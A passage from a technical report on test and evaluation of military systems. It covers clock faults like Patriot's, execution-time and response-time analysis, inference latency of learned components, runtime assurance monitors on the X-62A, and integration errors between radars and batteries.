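A correct clock would have given the battery a chance to fire, but the interceptors might still have missed. The Patriot project manager claimed success against about 70 per cent of the Scuds his office assessed as threats, but Davis testified that the supporting documents did not justify this claim. GAO's later report, *Operation Desert Storm* (1992), found strong evidence of a destroyed target for only about 9 per cent of Patriot launches. GAO could not establish the true success rate because the Army had not collected the necessary data.

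### Tests that would have exposed the fault

An endurance test runs the system for at least as long as its users might, and checks that it still does its job. Checking only for crashes would have missed the fault at Dhahran, where the battery was still running after 100 hours. Testers need to inject simulated targets throughout the run and plot the position error against running time. On Patriot, the errors at one, four and eight hours would have fallen on a straight line, which testers could have extended to the 50 per cent limit. After the attack, the Army ran an endurance test to check that long runs did not cause other problems.

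*Understanding and Fixing Complex Faults in Embedded Cyberphysical Systems* (2021) calls the Patriot fault an "aging-related bug". Such faults worsen the longer a system runs, but others appear suddenly. For example, a 24-bit counter of tenths of a second runs out after 19.4 days, and the software may work perfectly until then. The port's drone defence has to run for 30 days without a restart, so extrapolating from its first week would miss this failure. Testers can save time by setting the clock to just before the counter runs out, and again to just before the 30-day limit. This exposes faults that depend on the clock value, but not memory that gradually fills up or equipment that overheats, so testers also need at least one full 30-day run.

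To check that clocks are consistent, testers give the same clock reading to every routine that converts time and compare the results. Comparing the time on the operator's screen with an outside reference could miss a mismatch, because the screen might use an accurate routine while the tracker uses an inaccurate one. The permitted difference depends on the target's speed and the position error allowed. If timing may contribute at most 10 metres of error for a target moving at 2,000 metres per second, two conversions may differ by no more than 10 ÷ 2,000 = 0.005 seconds. The difference between Patriot's old and new conversions would have exceeded this limit after the system had run for about an hour and a half.

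Testers also have to run the system against its fastest targets at the end of a long run. Against a Mach 2 aircraft, the Patriot clock error would have taken about 60 hours to shift the gate by 137 metres. Patriot would therefore have passed a 48-hour endurance test with simulated aircraft. It would also have passed a test with simulated Scuds straight after start-up, because the fault appears only when a test combines a long run with a fast target.

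Testers should repeat the combined test after every software change. The Army and its contractor first adapted Patriot to the faster Scud in less than a week in August 1990, according to Davis, and GAO counted six modifications during the conflict. A test of only the new conversion routine would have missed the fault, because the routine was accurate and the fault was in the places that did not call it, though concentrating on new code might have been reasonable with so little time. After a partial fix, testers should list every place that needs the change, confirm that each one has it, and then test the complete program.

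### How long a task can take

A system with a correct clock can still deliver its output too late. To rule this out, evaluators start with the worst-case execution time of each task, such as updating the tracks or ranking the threats. This is the longest the task can take to run uninterrupted on a given processor, over all possible inputs and starting conditions.

Suppose testers run a tracking routine 10,000 times and the slowest run takes 7.8 milliseconds. The worst case is at least that long, but the testers don't know how much longer it could be. The slowest input might be an arrangement of 40 crossing tracks that never came up in the test. Wilhelm, Engblom and colleagues warn in *The Worst-Case Execution Time Problem* that measurements will in general underestimate the worst case, although most of industry relied on measurements at the time.

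Static analysis examines the program without running it. An analysis tool traces the possible paths through the code, finds the maximum number of times each loop can repeat, and combines this with a model of the processor to calculate an upper bound on the execution time. The bound is safe if the model is correct, but it may be higher than necessary, for example 12 milliseconds for a routine that never takes more than 9. No method can find such a bound for every program, so programmers of time-critical software have to restrict what they write, for instance by giving every loop a maximum count.

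Modern processors complicate both methods. They keep recently used instructions and data in a small, fast memory called a cache, and they predict which instructions will come next. The time a single instruction takes can therefore vary by several orders of magnitude with the processor's state. On the Motorola ColdFire 5307 processor, failing to find an instruction in the cache could even make a whole task finish sooner, because the delay prevented a wrong prediction that would have slowed the task more. A tester who clears the cache before each run to measure the longest time may therefore underestimate it.

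An evaluator should ask for both the longest observed time and the calculated bound. If they are close, each supports the other. If the bound is much higher, either the tests missed slow cases or the analysis is too pessimistic, and somebody needs to find out which. If an observed time is above the bound, the analysis is wrong. Trained models also need time on a processor that other tasks may share, and they have further timing problems of their own.

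### Response times on a shared processor

A task's response time runs from when it is ready to start until it finishes, so it includes time spent waiting for other tasks. Many real-time systems give each task a fixed priority and let a higher-priority task interrupt a lower-priority one. Response-time analysis calculates the longest delay this can cause.

Suppose three tasks share a processor. Task 1 takes 2 milliseconds and runs every 10, task 2 takes 4 and runs every 20, and task 3 takes 9 and runs every 50. Task 1 has the highest priority and task 3 the lowest. NC State University's *Concepts for Response Time Analysis* (2025) teaches engineers to start by assuming that all three tasks become ready at once, which gives 2 + 4 + 9 = 15 milliseconds for task 3. They then check whether any higher-priority task becomes ready again within those 15 milliseconds. Task 1 becomes ready again at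 10 milliseconds and adds another 2, making 17. Nothing else becomes ready before 17 milliseconds, so task 3 always finishes within 17 milliseconds of becoming ready.

Suppose a software update raises the execution time of task 2 from 4 to 9 milliseconds. The first estimate for task 3 is 2 + 9 + 9 = 20 milliseconds, and the table shows the repeated calculation.

| Current estimate | Time for task 1 | Time for task 2 | Time for task 3 | New estimate |
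|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 ms | 2 runs, 4 ms | 1 run, 9 ms | 9 ms | 22 ms |
| 22 ms | 3 runs, 6 ms | 2 runs, 18 ms | 9 ms | 33 ms |
| 33 ms | 4 runs, 8 ms | 2 runs, 18 ms | 9 ms | 35 ms |
| 35 ms | 4 runs, 8 ms | 2 runs, 18 ms | 9 ms | 35 ms |

Adding 5 milliseconds to task 2 delays task 3 by 18 milliseconds, because task 2 runs once more and task 1 runs twice more during the longer wait. Task 3 still finishes before its next run is due at 50 milliseconds. But if the next step in the decision chain needs the result within 30 milliseconds, the update makes the result too late, even though nobody changed task 3.

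Processor load is a poor guide to this problem. In the example, it rises from 58 to 83 per cent, which still leaves the processor idle for a sixth of the time. Burns and Wellings (2001) give a threshold of 78 per cent for three tasks, below which tasks with suitable priorities always finish before their next run is due. At higher loads they may or may not finish in time, and in one of Burns and Wellings' examples three tasks meet every deadline at 100 per cent load.

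Audsley, Burns and colleagues (1993), in *Applying New Scheduling Theory to Static Priority Pre-emptive Scheduling*, give the general equation, which they also solve by repeated substitution:

Rᵢ = Cᵢ + Bᵢ + Σ ⌈Rᵢ ÷ Tⱼ⌉ × Cⱼ

Rᵢ is the response time of task i, and Cᵢ is its worst-case execution time. Bᵢ is the longest time the task may have to wait for a lower-priority task to release a shared resource, such as a table of tracks. The sum covers every higher-priority task j, with execution time Cⱼ and period Tⱼ. The brackets mean rounding up to a whole number of runs. In the example above, Bᵢ is zero because the tasks share no data.

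Audsley and colleagues applied a version of this equation to 18 tasks in an aircraft's weapons-management system. An older analysis could guarantee deadlines for only the 8 highest-priority tasks. The new one predicted that every task except task 11 would meet its deadline. In earlier simulations, task 11 had occasionally missed its deadline, but task 16 had also missed one once, although the equation gave it a response time of 145 milliseconds against a limit of 200.

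This probably happened because the inputs left out some of the time spent switching between tasks and running the scheduler. An increase of only 3.2 per cent would have pushed task 16 past 150 milliseconds, when several higher-priority tasks become ready again, and the added interruptions could have made it miss its deadline. A margin of 55 milliseconds was not enough here. Evaluators should therefore repeat the calculation with every execution time raised by a few per cent, to see whether any response time jumps.

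Tests alone may not reveal these jumps, because the worst case may be rare in ordinary running. It requires several tasks to become ready at an unlucky moment while each takes its longest time. Testers can use the analysis to find this combination and then force it on the real computer.

Late messages from other computers can also make a task miss its deadline. Audsley and colleagues describe a high-priority task that takes 3 units of time and runs every 12, and a lower-priority task that takes 6 units and has a deadline of 10. The lower-priority task normally finishes within 9 units. However, if the message that starts the high-priority task can arrive up to 4 units late, a late run may be followed by a punctual one only 8 units later. Both runs can then interrupt the lower-priority task, which finishes after 12 units and misses its deadline.

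When a decision chain runs across several computers, a late result from one delays the start of work on the next. Evaluators need to add the worst-case response times of all the steps to the worst-case delays of the messages between them, then compare the total with the deadline for the whole chain. They should not use averages for this check, because a chain that meets its deadline on average may still miss it in the worst case.

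### Clocks that have to agree

The clocks in the separate computers also need to match. An ordinary quartz clock may run fast or slow by 10 parts in a million, ten times the relative error in Patriot's conversion. Two such clocks, one fast and one slow, could drift more than seven seconds apart in 100 hours. Networked units therefore have to correct their clocks regularly, from a shared source such as satellite navigation or by exchanging messages.

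In an example exchange, unit A sends a message when its clock reads 0 milliseconds. Unit B receives it at 130 by its own clock and replies at 140, and A receives the reply when A's clock reads 50. B's clock appears to be 130 milliseconds ahead on the outward trip, where the travel time adds to the clock difference, and 90 ahead on the return, where it subtracts. The average, 110 milliseconds, is the estimated difference between the clocks.

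This works only if both trips take the same time. If the outward message took 35 milliseconds and the reply took 5, B is really 95 milliseconds ahead, so the estimate is wrong by 15 milliseconds. For a target moving at 2,000 metres per second, that puts the position off by 30 metres. Repeating the exchange over the same uneven link will not remove the error. Testers have to compare the clocks independently, for example by sending one electrical pulse to both units through cables of equal length and comparing the times they record.

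Even with synchronised clocks, the time stamp on a measurement should give the moment when the radar took it, because the target keeps moving while the data travel. If the receiver treats an old position as current, the error is the target's speed multiplied by the delay. A delay of 0.2 seconds causes an error of 9 metres for a drone at 45 metres per second, 50 metres for an airliner at 250 metres per second, and 400 metres for a missile at 2,000 metres per second.

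With an accurate timestamp, the receiver can correct most of this error by moving the track forward along its course. The remaining error depends on how sharply the target manoeuvres. An aircraft accelerating at 50 metres per second squared, about five times gravity, departs from its predicted position by 1 metre after 0.2 seconds and by 25 metres after one second. The correction is much less accurate if the receiver stamps the data on arrival. If messages take between 50 and 250 milliseconds, subtracting the average delay still leaves timing errors of up to 100 milliseconds, in which the airliner travels 25 metres.

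A flight test can separate timing errors from other position errors. Testers fly an aircraft that records its own position accurately, and compare that record with the system's track at several speeds. Suppose the track lags the aircraft by 14 metres at 100 metres per second and by 34 metres at 300. The lag grows by 20 metres when the speed rises by 200 metres per second, which indicates a time error of 0.1 seconds. The other 4 metres do not depend on speed and may come from a badly aligned radar. If testers used only one speed, they could not distinguish the two errors, and a technician might realign the radar when the main fault was in its clock.

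Testers should also interrupt the synchronisation and check that each unit reports its growing timing uncertainty to the others. They should test restarts too. Restarting a Patriot battery set its clock to zero, which was harmless as long as the battery used that clock only for its own tracking. In a network that shares time stamps, a unit whose clock reset to zero could label new measurements as several days old. Testers can restart one unit while several follow the same aircraft, then check that the others neither lose the track nor create a second one.

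## Guarding against late or wrong outputs of a learned component

Response-time analysis requires a worst-case execution time for every task. That time is hard to determine for a trained model, even one that does the same arithmetic on every image. A model can also meet its deadline and still produce a wrong output. Evaluators therefore have to measure how late a model's outputs can be and check what the rest of the system does when an output is late or wrong.

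### Why a fixed network takes a varying time

A typical image-recognition network has a fixed sequence of layers, so for a given image size it performs the same number of multiplications and additions whether the image shows an empty sky or forty drones. Some networks vary the amount of computation, for example by stopping early on easy images, and testers should ask which kind they have. But even a fixed network's running time varies, because it depends on more than arithmetic.

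The network's parameters and intermediate results have to move between memory and the processor. In many embedded computers, the graphics processor (GPU) that runs the network shares memory with the general processor that runs everything else, so the network waits if the tracker or a video recorder is using the memory heavily. The general processor also has to start each piece of work on the GPU, and it may be too busy to do so immediately.

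A hot chip also runs at a lower clock speed. Suppose the port's camera delivers 20 images a second, or one every 50 milliseconds, and the network takes 40 milliseconds to process each one. If the chip drops to 70 per cent of its normal speed, processing takes 57 milliseconds (40 ÷ 0.7), and the network can't keep up with the camera.

If images arrive faster than the component can process them, at 57 milliseconds each, a queue forms. Each new image waits about 7 milliseconds longer than the one before, so after ten seconds the outputs are about 1.4 seconds old. A drone flying at 45 metres per second moves 64 metres in that time. The designer can prevent this by discarding old images and processing only the newest, though the tracker then gets fewer measurements. A report that gives only the processing time doesn't show whether the system queues old images or discards them.

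A crowded scene adds work outside the detection network, so a flock of birds could slow a system even if it correctly ignored every bird. Many systems pass each detected object to a second network for identification. If detection takes 20 milliseconds and identification takes 3 per object, five objects need 35 milliseconds and forty need 140. Detectors also tend to draw several overlapping boxes around one object, and ordinary software removes the duplicates by comparing boxes. A simple version that compares every pair makes 190 comparisons for 20 boxes and 79,800 for 400.

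### Recent measurements

*Architecture Dependent Temporal Observability Under Deployment Interference in Edge Inference Systems* (2026) compares two ways of running one model on the same computer with the same input. One uses TensorRT, Nvidia's software for running trained models on its GPUs. The other uses ORT, a general-purpose alternative, which ran the model on the CPU. Some runs also had extra load on the memory or storage. The 99th percentile is the time that 99 per cent of the timings did not exceed, averaged here over the runs.

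| Software and condition | Timings | Mean | 99th percentile | Slowest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TensorRT, no added load | 500 | 1.23 ms | 1.28 ms | 3.92 ms |
| TensorRT, light memory load | 2,000 | 1.47 ms | 1.61 ms | 6.79 ms |
| TensorRT, storage load | 300 | 1.49 ms | 2.32 ms | 2.88 ms |
| ORT, no added load | 500 | 171 ms | 220 ms | 250 ms |
| ORT, light memory load | 500 | 178 ms | 209 ms | 265 ms |

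With no added load, TensorRT's 99th-percentile time was only 4 per cent above its mean, but its longest time was more than three times the mean. Storage load raised the mean by 21 per cent and the 99th percentile by 82 per cent, so someone looking only at the averages would have missed most of the change.

The samples are too small to reveal much about rare delays. Each run had 100 timings, so its 99th percentile depends on the slowest one or two. This may be why memory load appeared to lower ORT's 99th percentile while raising both its mean and its slowest time. The memory-load test of TensorRT also had four times as many timings as the test without load, so it was more likely to include a slow one.

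*GDEV-AI* (2026), by contrast, reports little gap between the median and 99th-percentile processing times on two server processors. On the newer one, an image-recognition network took about 24.8 milliseconds at the median and 25.0 at the 99th percentile. But the time rose sharply when the processor handled more images together in a batch. A batch of eight took 174 milliseconds, seven times as long as one image. A system whose timing varies little on a fixed workload may therefore still run late in a crowded scene.

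GPUs handle batches better because they do many calculations in parallel. *Accelerating VLA Inference with Perturbation Informed Execution* (2026) timed a robot-control model on two Nvidia Jetson computers, which are small enough for robots and drones. The Jetson Orin took 310 milliseconds to produce one sequence of movements and 677 milliseconds to produce twenty together. The newer Jetson Thor took 127 and 267 milliseconds. On both computers, a batch of twenty took only about twice as long as a single sequence, but on the Orin it would still miss a 500-millisecond deadline.

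The paper's percentages don't match its table. The text gives an increase of 10.9 per cent on the Orin between batches of ten and twenty, but the times in the table rise from 464 to 677 milliseconds, or 46 per cent. The paper's figures for the extra time per sequence match the table, so the percentage is probably wrong. An evaluator who gets a summary like this from a contractor should ask for the individual timings.

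*GPU-resident Execution for Timing-predictable Sensor Processing Systems* (2026) measured how background work affects the timing of inferences (single uses of a trained model) on a workstation GPU, with 50,000 inferences in each measurement. In one design the CPU started each inference, and in the other the GPU ran the loop by itself. On a quiet computer, the two designs had similar slowest times. When the CPU had other work, the first design produced occasional very slow inferences, and did so again when the test was repeated. The second design's times varied by no more than 86 microseconds for any of the five models. A workstation differs from an embedded computer, but the comparison is a good argument against timing a model on an otherwise idle machine.

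A system can also keep its outputs on time by giving up accuracy. *RAMS* (2026) tested software on a Jetson Orin that switches to smaller models as the load rises. The mean time fell from about 10 milliseconds at idle to about 4 under heavy load, and with most of the switching rules the 99th percentile was below 5. Smaller models generally make more errors, however, and the system used its smallest one when it was busiest, so a graph of time against load would show the faster outputs but not any loss of accuracy. Testers of such a weapon should record which model produced each output, and check each model's false-hostile and missed-threat rates separately.

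### Measuring the slow cases

Percentages can make frequent delays sound rare. At 20 images a second, a delay that affects one image in 1,000 occurs every 50 seconds on average. The table shows how often delays would occur during the port system's required 30 days of running, in which it processes about 52 million images.

| Share of images delayed | Average time between delays | Delays in 30 days |
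|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 5 seconds | 518,400 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 50 seconds | 51,840 |
| 1 in a million | 13.9 hours | 52 |

The 99th percentile of inference time does not measure how slow the slowest 1 per cent of inferences are, and at about 20 inferences a second, one of these occurs every five seconds on average. Testers should report the 99.9th and higher percentiles, along with the slowest time and the length of the run. Even 50,000 inferences cover only 42 minutes of operation at the port.

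It also matters whether the delays are consecutive. If ten late images are spread over several minutes, the tracker can bridge each gap by prediction, but ten in a row leave it without new data for half a second. Testers should therefore record the longest run of late outputs as well as the total.

Testers have to measure the timings on the computer that will go into the weapon, with the same software, power settings and cooling. Other tasks should run at full load, and the scenes should contain as many objects as the requirement allows. A useful test for the port would run the equipment for six hours in a chamber at 45 °C, under lamps that imitate direct sun, and feed it recordings with 40 tracks. Testers would log the chip's temperature, its clock speed and the number of objects with each timing. If the slow outputs began when the clock speed fell, the cause would be heat, and a faster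 network would help only if it also produced less heat.

The measured delay can depend on where timing starts and stops. The CPU usually hands work to the GPU and continues without waiting, so a badly placed timer may measure only the handover. Timing should run from the sensor reading's time stamp until the next step in the decision chain can use the output.

Laboratory methods can also leave out delays that matter in the field. In the GPU-resident experiment, the researchers loaded the images into memory beforehand and discarded 5,000 warm-up inferences. That makes sense when comparing two designs, but a real camera takes time to deliver images, and a battery may have to work immediately after a restart. Testers should time the first outputs after start-up separately.

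### Estimating a delay nobody has seen

No practical test will show every delay that could occur in years of service, and GPU makers often don't publish enough detail for static analysis. Some engineers therefore estimate rare delays statistically, using extreme-value theory.

In one common method, testers divide a long run into blocks, such as 1,000 images each, and keep only the slowest time from each block. They fit a probability distribution to these slowest times and use it to estimate longer delays than any they observed. The delay that a block exceeds with probability p is:

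x = μ + (σ ÷ ξ) × [(−ln(1 − p))^(−ξ) − 1]

Here μ sets the distribution's location, σ its spread and ξ the shape of its tail. If ξ is negative, delays have an upper limit (the Weibull type). If ξ is positive, the probability of very long delays decreases slowly with their length (the Fréchet type). If ξ is zero (the Gumbel type), the formula becomes x = μ − σ × ln(−ln(1 − p)).

Suppose μ is 40 milliseconds and σ is 2 milliseconds. The port system processes 51,840 blocks in 30 days, so a delay it exceeds about once in that time has p = 1 ÷ 51,840.

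| Type | Typical slowest time in 50 seconds | Time exceeded about once in 30 days |
|---|---|---|
| Weibull, ξ = −0.2 | 40.7 ms | 49 ms |
| Gumbel, ξ = 0 | 40.7 ms | 62 ms |
| Fréchet, ξ = 0.2 | 40.8 ms | 118 ms |

The three types are almost indistinguishable in a typical block, but with a deadline of 50 milliseconds the first passes and the other two fail. The type has to be chosen from the data, which contain few of the extreme delays needed to tell the types apart. *Worst-Case Convergence Time of ML Algorithms via Extreme Value Theory* (2024), in its review of earlier work, cites an experiment on an embedded computer in which execution times could follow any of the three types. Assuming one type in advance could therefore make the estimate unsafe.

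The method also assumes that the blocks are roughly independent and all come from the same conditions. This assumption fails if heat starts to slow the chip only after two hours and the test lasts one, or if a daily maintenance task never ran during the test. The 2024 review reports similar advice from Lima and Bate, who recommend controlling the conditions during measurement and finding out how well they represent those in operation.

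An extreme-value estimate helps engineers compare designs and decide whether to test longer, but it is weaker than a calculated bound, so the system still needs a safe response to an output that arrives later than predicted.

### How runtime assurance works

Runtime assurance guards against late or wrong outputs by surrounding the learned component with simpler software. A monitor checks the component's inputs and outputs and the behavior of the vehicle or weapon. A switching rule determines when to stop using the component's output and switch to a backup, which must be simple enough for engineers to verify by ordinary methods.

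The F-16's automatic ground collision avoidance system works in this way, although it supervises a human pilot rather than a learned component. *Safety Guardrails in the Sky* (Singletary, Cohen and colleagues, 2026) describes how the system compares the aircraft's predicted path with the terrain. If it predicts a collision, it rolls the wings level and pulls the aircraft up, regardless of why the pilot is flying towards the ground.

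Consider an armed uncrewed ground vehicle that a trained model steers at 15 metres per second. The monitor uses a separate distance sensor, and the backup is to brake in a straight line. The rule must switch while the vehicle still has room to stop, so its distance has to include the monitor's own delay. Suppose a sensor reading takes 0.1 seconds to reach the monitor, the monitor may wait 0.1 seconds for its next check, the check and the switch take 0.05 seconds, and the brakes need 0.15 seconds to take hold. The total is 0.4 seconds. With braking at 3 metres per second squared, the stopping distance is:

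distance = speed × delay + speed² ÷ (2 × braking)

15 × 0.4 + 15² ÷ (2 × 3) = 6 + 37.5 = 43.5 m

If the rule took effect only when an obstacle was 37.5 metres away, which is enough for the braking alone, the vehicle would hit it. An extra delay of 0.2 seconds on a hot day would add another 3 metres. Wet ground matters more, because if it reduced the braking to 2 metres per second squared, the vehicle would need 62 metres to stop. A vehicle that switched at 43.5 metres would then reach the obstacle at almost 9 metres per second. The requirement should state the worst braking and the longest delay for which the rule has to work, and the designer should add a margin for errors in the measured distance.

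The sensor's range then limits the vehicle's speed. If the sensor detects obstacles reliably only within 40 metres, the vehicle must stay below about 14.3 metres per second, even if the trained model can detect them much farther away.

A monitor can handle late outputs in a similar way. At the port, it could check the time stamp of the image used to compute each output. If no output based on a recent image arrived on time, the system would respond as it does to an input outside the valid domain. Checking only that outputs keep arriving is not enough, because a component stuck on one image may keep sending the same output.

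The designer also has to decide when the learned component gets control back. If it regains control as soon as the danger passes, it may immediately repeat the action that caused the switch, and control will pass back and forth.

### A monitor on a fighter jet

Singletary and colleagues tested a more gradual design on the X-62A, a modified two-seat F-16 that the US Air Force uses to try out flight-control software. Their monitor, Guardrails, mixes the pilot's command with the backup's:

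command = (1 − λ) × pilot's command + λ × backup command

The backup is a 180-degree turn at constant altitude. The computer repeatedly simulates this turn from the aircraft's current state and finds the smallest safety margin, h, along the way. It then gives the backup a weight of λ = e^(−βh), where β is a constant the designers choose. Far from any limit, λ is close to zero and the pilot has almost full control. When βh falls to 0.7, the pilot and the backup have about equal weight, and at zero margin the backup has full control.

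In September 2024 the team flew five flights with 14 test points at Edwards Air Force Base in California. A pilot tried to break limits on altitude, position and g-force. The aircraft stayed between its altitude limits of 18,700 and 22,700 feet and inside its permitted area.

Singletary and colleagues report success on all 14 test points and claim that the monitor maintained the safety limits in every test, but their graphs show small exceptions. Where the limit was 4 g, the measured force exceeded it by a fraction of a g. The software had kept its command within the limit, but the aircraft's response was more complicated than the modeled one. A margin on the command would probably have prevented this. The exceptions still show that a mathematical guarantee about a model applies to the aircraft only to the extent that the model is accurate.

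The aircraft also bobbed up and down when the pilot pushed against an altitude limit, as control shifted between the pilot and the backup. A stronger response from the backup would reduce the motion but leave the pilot with less control. In some tests the aircraft lost speed rapidly. The monitor had no limits on speed, pitch angle or angle of attack, and the team suggests adding limits on the two angles.

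The flights are good evidence that such a monitor can work on a fast aircraft, but weaker evidence that it can work with a learned agent, because a person flew every test. A person trying to break a limit tests the monitor hard, but a trained agent might issue a rapid sequence of commands that no pilot would think of. Singletary runs a company, 3Laws, that develops safety software of this kind, so it would be valuable for an independent group to repeat the tests.

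### Where a monitor cannot help

Runtime assurance needs a backup that is safe in the current situation. A ground vehicle can usually stop, but an aircraft just after take-off may have too little height to recover. The problem is worse for an air-defence battery, because holding fire is the wrong response to a missile. To choose the right backup, the monitor would have to identify the object, which is the task the learned component was meant to perform.

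The monitor also needs information that is still correct when the learned component's information is wrong. If both use the same camera and dust on it hides an obstacle, both will classify the road as clear. Running a second copy of the software on another computer doesn't prevent this, but a different kind of sensor may, if it still works in the dust.

Wrong classifications are the hardest errors for a monitor to catch. A monitor can measure whether a vehicle is too close to a wall, and it can reject a contradiction, such as a helicopter flying at 600 metres per second. But when a classifier labels a friendly aircraft hostile, the output may arrive on time, in the right format and with high confidence, just as a correct label would. The monitor therefore needs other evidence, which may be missing for the same aircraft that the classifier gets wrong. Many designs leave this check to an operator,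 who can help only with enough time and information to see that the label is wrong.

Runtime assurance can enforce the conditions around a classification decision, such as fresh data, valid inputs and a permitted area, but it can't make a poor classifier accurate. A contractor who cites a safety monitor as protection against false hostile labels should have to show what evidence the monitor uses.

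### Testing the monitor

A verified monitor still needs testing, because its designers may have wrong assumptions about the vehicle or the sensors. Testers can begin by replacing the learned component with a program that deliberately misbehaves. It might command full acceleration towards a wall, freeze, reply late or produce impossible values. They then measure the time from the fault to the backup's first effect, with the computer fully loaded. In the ground-vehicle example, a delay above 0.4 seconds would make the 43.5 metres too short.

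Testers should also test the backup from the worst states in which the rule might trigger it. A vehicle that stops well on a flat road at 10 metres per second may not do so at 15 on a wet slope. Testers should compare the vehicle's real path with the path that the monitor predicted, since the prediction determines when to switch. They also need to break the monitor's sensors, one at a time and then together.

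A monitor can also fail by acting too often. If it makes 20 checks a second and raises one false alarm per million checks, it will interrupt the system about every 14 hours. Crews may switch off a monitor that keeps interrupting them, so the specification should limit false alarms as well as missed faults.

Testers should log every intervention by the monitor, even when the trial ends well. Suppose an uncrewed vehicle completes 100 runs without a collision, but the monitor had to brake in 30 of them. The learned driver and the monitor have a good record together, but that record depends on the monitor, and the learned driver's own record isn't good.

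In its guidebook on autonomous systems, the Department of Defense lists runtime assurance as a test method. A protective layer of this kind lets testers try an agent before they know whether it is safe, as it did in the best-known flights of learned agents in a fighter.

### Learned agents on the X-62A

The Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA) ran these flights with the Air Force in its Air Combat Evolution programme. In December 2022, machine-learning agents controlled the flight path of a fighter, the X-62A, for the first time, according to DefenseScoop (2024). The programme had made 21 test flights by September 2023, when the X-62A flew against a crewed F-16.

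According to Edwards Air Force Base, the team had the agents fly defensive manoeuvres before moving on to nose-to-nose encounters. The aircraft came within 2,000 feet of each other at 1,200 miles per hour. If that was their closing speed, they were just over a second apart.

The agents flew with two layers of protection. The first was the X-62A's "safety trips", which monitor more than 200 limits to keep the aircraft within a safe range. The Air Current reports that this system dates from the late 1990s and that engineers left it unchanged when they upgraded the aircraft to run machine-learning models. The Air Force therefore had decades of experience with the system before using it with a learned agent. The second was a pair of pilots on board with a switch to turn the agent off. AVweb's *DARPA Teaches AI How To Dogfight* states that the pilots never had to take over, but this doesn't show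 how often the safety trips intervened.

Defense News (2024) reported that officials declined to say how many of the dogfights the X-62A won. Lt. Col. Ryan Hefron, who managed the programme, said its purpose was to show that the team could test such agents safely. This is a reasonable aim for a first series, and the flights are evidence that the team can. Edwards Air Force Base goes further and presents the dogfights as proof that aerospace can use such AI safely. Twenty-one flights, protected by two pilots and a proven monitor, are too little evidence of how safe the agents would be without that protection.

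The agents also kept changing, as the team altered more than 100,000 lines of flight-critical software over the 21 flights and sometimes uploaded new versions while the aircraft was in the air. A good result from one flight may therefore have come from software that had been replaced by the next. Some changes were probably necessary, since DARPA acknowledged after the first flights that the results differed in some ways from simulation, according to the Australian magazine ADBR.

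These tests left out most of the decision chain. *Training Environment for High Performance Reinforcement Learning* (2025) points out that the X-62A did not use real-world sensors, face uncooperative adversaries or operate in a contested environment. The agents showed that they could manoeuvre against an opponent, but the tests did not show whether they could find that opponent with a radar or tell it from a friendly aircraft.

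Later work may answer part of this question. The Aviationist (February 2026) reported on Lockheed Martin's tests of a missile-evasion agent on the X-62A, again with pilots on board who could disengage it. The aircraft is due to receive the PhantomStrike radar, which would let testers see whether agents can identify threats from sensor data.

### Uncrewed combat aircraft

The Air Force is also testing combat aircraft with no pilot on board to take over. Its Collaborative Combat Aircraft programme is developing semi-autonomous drones to fly beside crewed fighters and take directions from their pilots. The first two designs are General Atomics' YFQ-42A, which first flew in August 2025, and Anduril's YFQ-44A.

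On 6 April 2026 a YFQ-42A crashed shortly after take-off in the California desert. Nobody was hurt, but the aircraft was destroyed. The Air Force and the manufacturer, General Atomics, reviewed the accident together. *YFQ-42A Returns to Flight Testing* (General Atomics, 2026) attributes it to "an autopilot miscalculation for the weight and center of gravity of the aircraft". The company changed the software and announced on 21 May that flights had resumed.

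The company's president told Aviation Week that the fault behind the YFQ-42A crash came from a newly designed, high-performance autopilot, so it would be a mistake to count this as a crash of an "AI pilot". Air & Space Forces Magazine's *YFQ-42A Collaborative Combat Aircraft Returns to Flight with Software Fix After Crash* (2026) explains that the autopilot handles the basics of flying and is separate from the mission autonomy software, which carries out manoeuvres on a person's instructions. Shield AI and Collins Aerospace are developing the mission software for the programme.

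The accident illustrates the limits of runtime assurance. A backup autopilot that used the same wrong figures for weight and balance could have made the same error, and shortly after take-off an aircraft has little height to recover. It is better to catch such a fault on the ground, for example by comparing the figures in the software with the measured weight of the loaded aircraft. The public finding is too brief to show whether this would have worked. It leaves out whether the figures were wrong from the start or the autopilot miscalculated with correct ones, and why earlier tests had not exposed the fault.

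Col. Timothy Helfrich, who oversees the programme, told Breaking Defense that the response to the crash "validates our approach to accept acquisition/test risk instead of operational risk". Losing an uncrewed prototype in the desert is better than discovering the fault in combat, but this argument depends on the tests finding the serious faults before the aircraft enters service. The reviewers identified the cause of this crash, which gives little indication of how many other faults remain.

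In November 2026, a YFQ-42A launched an AIM-120 air-to-air missile from its internal bay after earlier flights with inert weapons (Singsit, 2026, *YFQ-42 CCA launches AIM-120 from internal bay*). It fired at a digital target over the Mojave Desert (Stassis, 2026, *YFQ-42A Vengeance becomes first CCA to fire air-to-air munition*). Such a launch can show that the missile leaves the bay cleanly and that the aircraft stays under control. But testers supply a digital target's position and identity, so the launch doesn't test whether the sensors and any trained classifier can find a real aircraft and identify it correctly.

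## Testing the parts together

In integration testing, testers join parts that have each passed their own tests and check whether the whole chain still gives the right result. The YFQ-42A's missile shot left out the connection between the weapon and the sensors that would have to find a real target.

### How sound parts fail together

Errors can occur when one program sends a measurement to another that uses a different reference point. Suppose the port's radar measures direction from true north, its camera mount measures from magnetic north, and the two differ there by 10 degrees. When the radar sends the direction of a drone 3 kilometres away, the camera points about 520 metres to one side of it. The same error can occur with height, because one program may measure it from sea level and another from the ground. Checks for impossible values don't catch these mistakes, since 80 and 90 degrees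 are both possible directions.

A small alignment error in one radar can make a single aircraft appear as two on the operator's screen. If a radar's mounting is off by 1 degree, every object appears about 17 metres out of place for each kilometre of distance. Suppose a second radar beside it is correctly aligned, and the software merges two tracks that lie within 300 metres of each other. An aircraft 15 kilometres away produces tracks 262 metres apart, and the operator sees one aircraft. At 20 kilometres the tracks are 349 metres apart, and the operator sees two. A trial flown entirely within 15 kilometres would miss the fault.

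Widening the merging distance to 500 metres would remove the duplicate, but the software could then merge two real aircraft flying 400 metres apart and assign one aircraft's identity to the other. A duplicate is especially dangerous when an aircraft's IFF reply attaches to only one of its two tracks, because the other track then looks like an aircraft that did not reply. Faults in IFF and in the air picture shared between units contributed to the Patriot fratricides of 2003.

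Units can also have conflicting information about which of them should fire. Suppose a command post assigns an incoming missile to battery 1, which is restarting and never receives the order. Battery 2's display shows the missile as assigned, so its crew turns to the next threat. Neither crew fires at the missile, though both have followed their rules. Testers can reproduce this by disconnecting a battery just after it gets an assignment and timing how long the command post takes to reassign the missile to another battery.

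### The misaligned battery at Tehran

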